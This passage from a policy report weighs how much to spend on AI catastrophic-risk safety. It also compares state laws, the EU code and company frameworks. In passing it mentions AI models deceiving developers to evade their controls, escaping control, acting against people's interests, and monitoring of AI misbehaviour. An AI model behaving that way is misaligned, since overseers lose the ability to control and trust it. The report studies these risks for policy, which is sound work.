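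| Range for the risk without spending | Jones's average of the best budgets | Best single budget, published model | Best single budget, units corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2% | 8.1% | about 10.6% | 0 |
| 0 to 10% | 20.7% | about 27% | about 5% |

In the published model, the best single budget is higher than the average of the best budgets in each simulation. The best budget is zero in a third of the simulations, but moderate spending in those cases wastes only a limited amount of money. When the risk is high and spending is effective, too small a budget leads to much larger losses, which raises the best single budget.

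Correcting the units reverses the comparison in the first row. The best budget is now zero in most of the simulations and positive in the rest, so the average of the best budgets is above zero. But the first dollar buys only about 50 cents' worth of safety on average, so a planner who can't tell the cases apart should spend nothing. A planner who spent the average budget would fund a program that costs more than it is worth.

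If the risk δ₀ is independent of the other inputs, it enters the equation only through its mean. A planner who thinks it could be anything from 0 to 2 percent, with a mean of 1 percent, should therefore choose the same budget as one who is sure it is 1 percent. Effectiveness, a, also enters the exponent, so the budget depends on more than the mean of a.

### Policies that help at any probability

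Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They say in their essay that such policies exist but leave the examples for later.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading AI conference help researchers find common ground, and it suggests better tools for measuring AI systems. People who expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and people who consider it a normal technology can both want to know what the systems can do. The paper also argues that people who disagree can agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, many experts accept that the danger of openly released models should be judged by how much risk they add to what would exist without them, though they disagree about the amount.

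*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends testing and safety systems that can grow with AI's capabilities, and research that reduces the uncertainties that matter for decisions. It also argues for starting immediately and prioritizing whatever can be done quickly. Some AI company leaders have forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and many preparations would not be ready by then.

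Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures fit the description well, because ordinary pandemics alone may justify their cost. Better computer security plausibly does too, since it protects companies from human criminals as well as AI agents. A two-year delay in AI development does not fit it, because the delay gives up a large benefit if the risk turns out to be tiny.

But a policy that helps at every probability may be far from the best one at a high probability. Englander raised this objection against Narayanan and Kapoor. We can test it by giving the government in the invented example a choice of two policies. We assume that survival is worth 120 years of consumption per person, as in Jones's baseline.

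- A testing program costs 5 percent of a year's consumption and saves 6 percent by preventing fraud and cyberattacks. It also removes a twentieth of the risk of extinction.
- A delay costs two years' consumption in lost growth and removes half of the risk.

The table shows the net benefit of each, compared with doing nothing, in years of consumption per person.

| If the chance of extinction is | Testing | Delay |
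|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | −1.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | −1.94 |
| 0.4% | 0.03 | −1.76 |
| 3% | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| 12% | 0.73 | 5.20 |
| Mean of the five (3.1%) | 0.20 | −0.14 |

Testing is worth doing at every estimate, and at the mean estimate it is better than the delay. Above a probability of about 3.7 percent, the delay is better. If the forecaster at 12 percent is right, a government that only runs tests will lose the equivalent of about four and a half years of consumption per person compared with one that chooses the delay, and testing will be only slightly better than doing nothing.

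Looking for policies that make sense under all the conflicting estimates is a good way to decide what to do first, because it doesn't require anyone to settle which estimate is right. A government may still have reason to do more, and some of these policies make stricter ones easier to adopt later. For example, a government that already has people who can test AI systems will recognize danger sooner and be better able to enforce a limit.

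### Giving extra weight to the worst case

Many people dislike betting on unknown probabilities. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even if they get to choose the colour. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Lashkari suggested that it might belong in Jones's model, where he wrote it as

max over a of min over π in Π: π × u(catastrophe) + (1 − π) × u(no catastrophe)

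Here a is the policy and Π is the set of probabilities that the government considers possible. The government calculates each policy's expected utility under the least favourable probability in Π, then picks the policy with the highest value.

In the example, the least favourable probability is always 12 percent. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 14.4 years of consumption, testing 13.7 and the delay 9.2, so the government chooses the delay. The four lower estimates do not affect the decision. If the government added a sixth forecaster who put the risk at 70 percent, it would have to plan for 70 percent, although the mean estimate would rise to about 14 percent.

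Under a milder rule, the government calculates the expected loss under each forecaster's estimate and gives more weight to estimates with larger losses, without ignoring the others. Suppose an estimate's weight increases by a factor of 2.7 for each additional ten years of consumption in expected losses. When considering a small policy change, the government then acts as though the probability of catastrophe were about 6.4 percent instead of 3.1 percent. If the weight increases by the same factor for every two years, the government acts as though the probability were 11.9 percent. Depending on how fast the weights increase, the rule ranges from using the mean to using the highest estimate, but it doesn't determine where in that range a government should be.

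The economist Rick van der Ploeg (2017) applied this idea to a government that is unsure whether climate scientists or climate deniers have the right model. Without ambiguity aversion, peak warming under the best policy rises with the deniers' credibility, from 3.4°C if they are certainly wrong to 7°C if they are certainly right. As ambiguity aversion increases, the best peak falls, and in the limit it is 3.4°C whatever probability the government gives to the deniers. He concluded that the best policy is insensitive to reasonable levels of scepticism.

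The result is less helpful for AI because people dispute what the bad case is, whereas climate scientists had a mainstream model that could serve as one. Under strong ambiguity aversion, the decision depends on the most pessimistic forecaster the government considers credible, so the argument shifts from the probability of catastrophe to which forecasters should count as credible.

Maximin, the simplest rule of this kind, ignores probabilities. A government that follows it chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example, extinction remains possible under all three options. Maximin would therefore reject the delay, because extinction after two years of lost consumption is slightly worse than extinction without that loss. The rule can thus recommend doing almost nothing, although people often associate it with extreme caution. It favours strict measures only if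 they eliminate the catastrophe.

The same problem affects a proposed treaty under which countries would stop any work that materially advances towards superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists two ways governments could get this decision wrong. If they don't sign and the danger is real, humanity may die out. If they halt the work unnecessarily, they may lose AI's economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and fall behind countries that don't sign or that break the rules. Maximin favours the treaty if it would rule out extinction. But if another country could build the same system anyway, extinction is possible whether or not a government signs, and maximin no longer gives that government a reason to sign.

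The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks maximin is generally a bad rule for regulation because it is likely to leave people worse off. He finds it attractive in only a few situations. In some, the worst case is fairly likely, or bad enough to be worth preventing even though it is improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also support prevention in those cases, so maximin adds nothing. The rule makes a difference when the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, or when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Even then, he sees a difficulty if removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains.

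Extinction is a yes-or-no event, so the fat tail doesn't help much here. The absence of probabilities is a more serious argument. Narayanan and Kapoor call the published estimates of extinction risk guesses. If they are right, AI meets Sunstein's condition, and their criticism of the forecasts could be used to support the strict policies they oppose. Their best defence is Sunstein's reservation about how much such policies sacrifice, since a ban could give up enormous gains. They also compare the reasoning behind such priorities with Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God however small the chance that he exists, because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss.

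Another rule takes both kinds of error into account. For each policy, a government can work out the largest regret, meaning the most it could lose compared with knowing the right probability, and choose the policy for which this is smallest. In the example, the delay's largest regret is 2.0 years of consumption, if the risk is 0.01 percent, and testing's is 4.5 years, if the risk is 12 percent, so the rule chooses the delay. But the result again depends on the extreme estimates. If the highest estimate were 6 percent, testing's largest regret would be 1.2 years, and the rule would choose testing.

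All of these rules require judging the probabilities, because someone must decide which estimates are credible enough to include. Taking the mean at least makes that judgement visible, because each estimate must be given a weight. Extra caution about ambiguity may still be reasonable, since extinction can't be undone and voters may not want officials to take such a risk based on a guess. A government that takes this approach should state how much extra weight it gives to the worst case, so that others can dispute the amount.

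### Paying for better information

A government can also spend money to find out which forecaster is right. In the invented example, testing is the better choice at the mean estimate, but the delay is much better if the risk is 12 percent. If the government could learn the right estimate before choosing, it would switch to the delay in that one case out of five and gain about 4.5 years of consumption per person. The information is therefore worth a fifth of that, or 0.9 years, which is about $50,000 per person at the American level of consumption and many times the cost of the testing program.

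Perfect information about extinction risk is unattainable, but weaker evidence can still be valuable. Suppose a research program would raise an alarm 80 percent of the time if the true risk were 12 percent, and 10 percent of the time if it were any of the lower figures. After an alarm, the mean estimate rises to 8.3 percent, and the government should choose the delay. Without an alarm, the mean falls to 1.5 percent, and the government should stay with testing. The program is worth about 0.6 years of consumption per person, two thirds of the value of certainty, even though one in three alarms would be false.

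Information is valuable only to the extent that it might change the decision. Without the forecaster at 12 percent, testing would be the best policy at all four remaining estimates, so learning which one was right would be worth nothing. Research that hardly changes anyone's mind is also worth little. An example is the question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project whose answer participants expected would barely narrow their disagreement.

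Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction forecasts as a basis for policy, but they think forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects can be useful, because forecasters can build up a track record. The questions still need to measure something that matters. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but found it almost meaningless for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams. They prefer to measure how AI changes people's work, and they want governments to change their policymaking so they can respond faster to new evidence.

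It may be easier to learn how well safety spending works than how large the total risk is. The break-even calculations depend as much on what the spending achieves as on the probability of catastrophe. Researchers can test some of its effects directly, for instance by measuring how much more misbehaviour a monitoring system catches when its budget doubles. Such tests don't show whether the monitoring would work on a far more capable system, but they would replace part of the guess that now moves the break-even threshold from under 1 percent to over 7 percent.

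Waiting for information is worthwhile only if the government can still act on it when it arrives. Lashkari points out that Jones's planner makes a single decision, while in reality people learn about the danger as they adopt the technology. Jones cites a finding by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when the harm it may cause is irreversible. A government that waits loses the benefits in the meantime but can still launch the system later. Once it has launched a dangerous system, it can't use what it learns to undo irreversible harm.

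This gives a delay a value that the table of net benefits leaves out. Suppose the government delays for three months, at a cost of 0.25 years of consumption, and runs the research program described above in that time. The research is worth 0.6 years of consumption, so the short delay is worthwhile even if it does not directly reduce the risk. A three-month delay without the research would cost the same and produce no information. A five-year delay for the same program would cost far more than the information is worth.

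## What do AI laws and company safety rules go by?

Lawmakers and AI companies have written their rules while forecasters still disagree. US state laws define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and companies define which model abilities trigger stricter safeguards. None of the rules described here sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or depends on whether the tail is fat.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

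California's SB 53 was the first law in the US on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It took effect on January 1, 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's model will materially contribute to either of two harms in a single incident:

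- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count.

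The same definition appears in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), part of the amended RAISE Act, and in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

The two thresholds are roughly consistent. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths come to $500 million, about half of the property threshold. Both thresholds are far smaller than the catastrophes that economists and forecasters have studied. The Forecasting Research Institute defines a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 16 million times as many deaths as 50.

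With a low threshold, the probability of crossing it should be easier to estimate, because incident records are more likely to eventually cover accidents that kill 50 people than extinction. But the threshold is only a minimum, and the value of a rule depends on how far above it the harm might go. Suppose a law costs companies $100 million a year. If it prevents only disasters that cost $1 billion, it must lower their yearly probability by 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, whereas a reduction of 1 in 34 million is enough if the disaster would kill everyone in the United States.

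The phrase "a single incident" also leaves out harm that builds up. If an AI system stole $2 million from each of a thousand companies in unrelated attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold. Mass unemployment and concentration of power, which Lashkari listed as possible AI disasters, would not count either.

### How likely is "foreseeable and material"?

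The definitions don't give a probability for "foreseeable and material", so how people interpret the phrase could change which risks companies have to manage. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage and a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American. The expected losses are $10 million and, at $10 million per life, $3.4 billion. Someone who looks only at likelihood might call the first risk material and dismiss the second, whose expected loss is 340 times as large.

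American courts have a well-known test that combines likelihood with severity. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Pindyck wanted policy to depend on the same three quantities. California's legislature came close to this idea when it wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But that sentence is in the law's findings, and the duties that follow don't require a company to compare the burden of a precaution with the expected harm.

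New York's original RAISE bill had a different standard. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, it required safeguards so that releasing a model would not create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant injury to 100 or more people. The harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, that would exclude a 3 percent chance of extinction. For catastrophic risk, the choice between "probable" and "foreseeable" therefore matters far more than whether the threshold is 100 people or 50.

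In May 2026, State Senator Gounardes introduced a bill to bring back a limit on the risk itself. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require regulators to set, by July 2028, minimum standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". It gives no number for "unreasonable" and would let the regulators decide what the word means.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

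The California law defines a catastrophe but lets the company decide how much risk of one to accept. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It must follow that framework, but it can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company with loose thresholds therefore complies with the law if it keeps to them.

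From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they have met their duties and how good their internal controls are. The audit doesn't have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even the largest fine is 0.3 percent of the property damage that would count as a catastrophe.

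The incident reports these laws require may eventually produce better data, but they will be of little use for estimating the slope of the tail, because companies don't have to report most small incidents. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. Most of the categories apply only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

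European law comes closer to Pindyck's terms. The EU AI Act defines risk in general as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. For the most advanced models, it adds systemic risk, which covers "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely. The definition sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

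Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter for the European Commission. Companies that sign the code estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, but they may do so in words instead of numbers. They also define levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the levels must be measurable and based on what a model can do. It considers the advance commitment important because it stops a company from loosening its standards just before a release. But because each company decides which levels are acceptable, two companies that sign the code can still accept very different risks.

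| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Harm that counts | Words for likelihood | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | The developer |
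| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California | The developer |
| EU AI Act and code | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; code is voluntary | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society, with no number | "Reasonably foreseeable" | The developer, in advance |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property | "Foreseeable, material" | Licensed verifiers assess the largest developers |

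The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill in the last row, could change the other rows. Its definition of catastrophe is close to the states' (Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). Under the bill's text, licensed outside organizations would assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" (Rep. Trahan's office, *The Frontier Act*). Representative Lori Trahan is revising the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws by executive action, but none of those measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

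### What companies use instead of a probability

Company frameworks mostly go by capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is far above the thresholds in the state laws. A model reaches the framework's High level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, for example by helping a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented ways of causing such harm, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

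Neither level depends on how often people would misuse the capability. If one company gives a High model to ten vetted laboratories and another gives an equally capable model to 100 million people, both models are at the same level, but the second is much more likely to be misused. A capability level can therefore determine when a company must act, but the company still has to judge how strong its safeguards should be. OpenAI's framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number for that.

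Capability thresholds have the advantage that researchers can test for them before anyone gets hurt. Researchers can measure whether novices plan a laboratory procedure better with a model's help, but they can't test how many people will try to start a pandemic. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template that companies can adapt to the EU code, bases its unacceptable levels on the scale and probability of harm, with a safety margin for uncertainty, but defines them as abilities, such as carrying out certain cyberattacks autonomously.

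Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that it had. This resembles Pindyck's advice to act on a threat that is "not totally improbable". The precaution was practical because the safeguards blocked a narrow range of requests and protected the model from theft, while customers could still use it.

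Anthropic has also published reports on the risk of its own models acting against people's interests. In the first, from October 2025, it rated the risk that such actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that overall judgement, though not with every argument for it. But nobody can compare the rating with a break-even probability, because "very low" could mean 1 in 100 to one reviewer and 1 in 100,000 to another.

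### Should there be a numerical limit?

Nuclear regulators have used numerical risk targets for decades. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents. Regulators also use a simpler benchmark, that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers estimate that rate by listing the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage and multiplying the probabilities of the failures in each one.

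Actual accidents provide a rough check. Five reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima suffered severe core damage, and power reactors worldwide have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years. That is one for every 4,000 reactor-years, so the industry as a whole has done worse than the American benchmark. Regulators can make this comparison because there are hundreds of reactors and because a core can melt without causing a global catastrophe.

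The calculations also helped identify likely problems, even when people distrusted the totals. A 1975 American study of reactor accidents found that small leaks and human error were important sources of risk. A review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its risk estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small loss of coolant that operators made worse.

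AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a similar role for numbers in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might bar a model from raising the chance of a cyberattack above a certain size by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, because it limits the harm that people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk, since the public bears it.

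Suppose a regulator limits the chance that a model helps cause a biological attack with more than 50 deaths to 1 in 10,000 a year. A company estimates that 100 people a year will try to use the model for such an attack, that 1 in 100 will get past the safeguards, and that 1 in 100 of those will succeed because of the model's help. Together, these estimates imply a 1 percent chance of such an attack each year, 100 times the limit. The company could comply by making its safeguards 100 times as hard to get past. An outsider could challenge any of the three estimates.

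But if each input could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to ten attacks a year. People would have noticed ten attacks, so the upper end is wrong, but the rest of the range still includes values above and below the limit. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose the most favourable inputs. This is the objection to using AI forecasts in policy, applied to a single product. A regulator could partly answer it by having independent analysts choose the inputs.

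A risk limit for each AI model also doesn't cap the total risk. If ten companies each release five models a year, and each model has the maximum allowed 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the combined risk is about 0.5 percent a year, assuming the models' risks are independent. Over ten years it is about 5 percent, roughly twice the 2.4 percent at which safety spending becomes worthwhile in Jones's corrected model. A regulator would need to divide an overall limit among the companies, as environmental regulators do with emissions permits.

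Companies also can't currently show that they meet very strict limits. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before building one. He cited the example of Arthur Compton, who reportedly accepted the first nuclear test after physicists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at slightly under three in a million. No argument about AI could currently justify a figure that low, because the possibility of a flaw in the argument would add far more risk than that. Ord and colleagues made the same point about other tiny estimates.

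### How close is this to Pindyck's view?

In 2012 Pindyck proposed a method for assessing climate catastrophes that starts with listing plausible disasters. The state laws include only that first step. They name weapons, unsupervised attacks and loss of control, and set a minimum size for each. Developers don't have to provide a probability, and nobody has to calculate what averting the disaster is worth.

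That omission does little harm for the duties these laws impose. Publishing a framework, reporting incidents and paying an auditor are cheap for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the break-even probability is low and almost any estimate of the risk exceeds it. California's legislature also weighed cost crudely when it exempted smaller companies to avoid burdening them. Pindyck's case for insurance supports measures like these even without an exact estimate of the risk.

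The stricter a safety rule is, the more important it is to compare the benefits it could delay with the risk it reduces. OpenAI's Critical level can require the company to hold back development until it has better safeguards, and the loss could be very large if a model would have brought faster growth or better medicine. The framework doesn't compare this loss with the reduction in risk. To do so, a company or regulator would need to estimate the probability of harm with and without the safeguards, at least as a range. California could ask for both estimates in the summaries of catastrophic risk that large developers already send to its Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.
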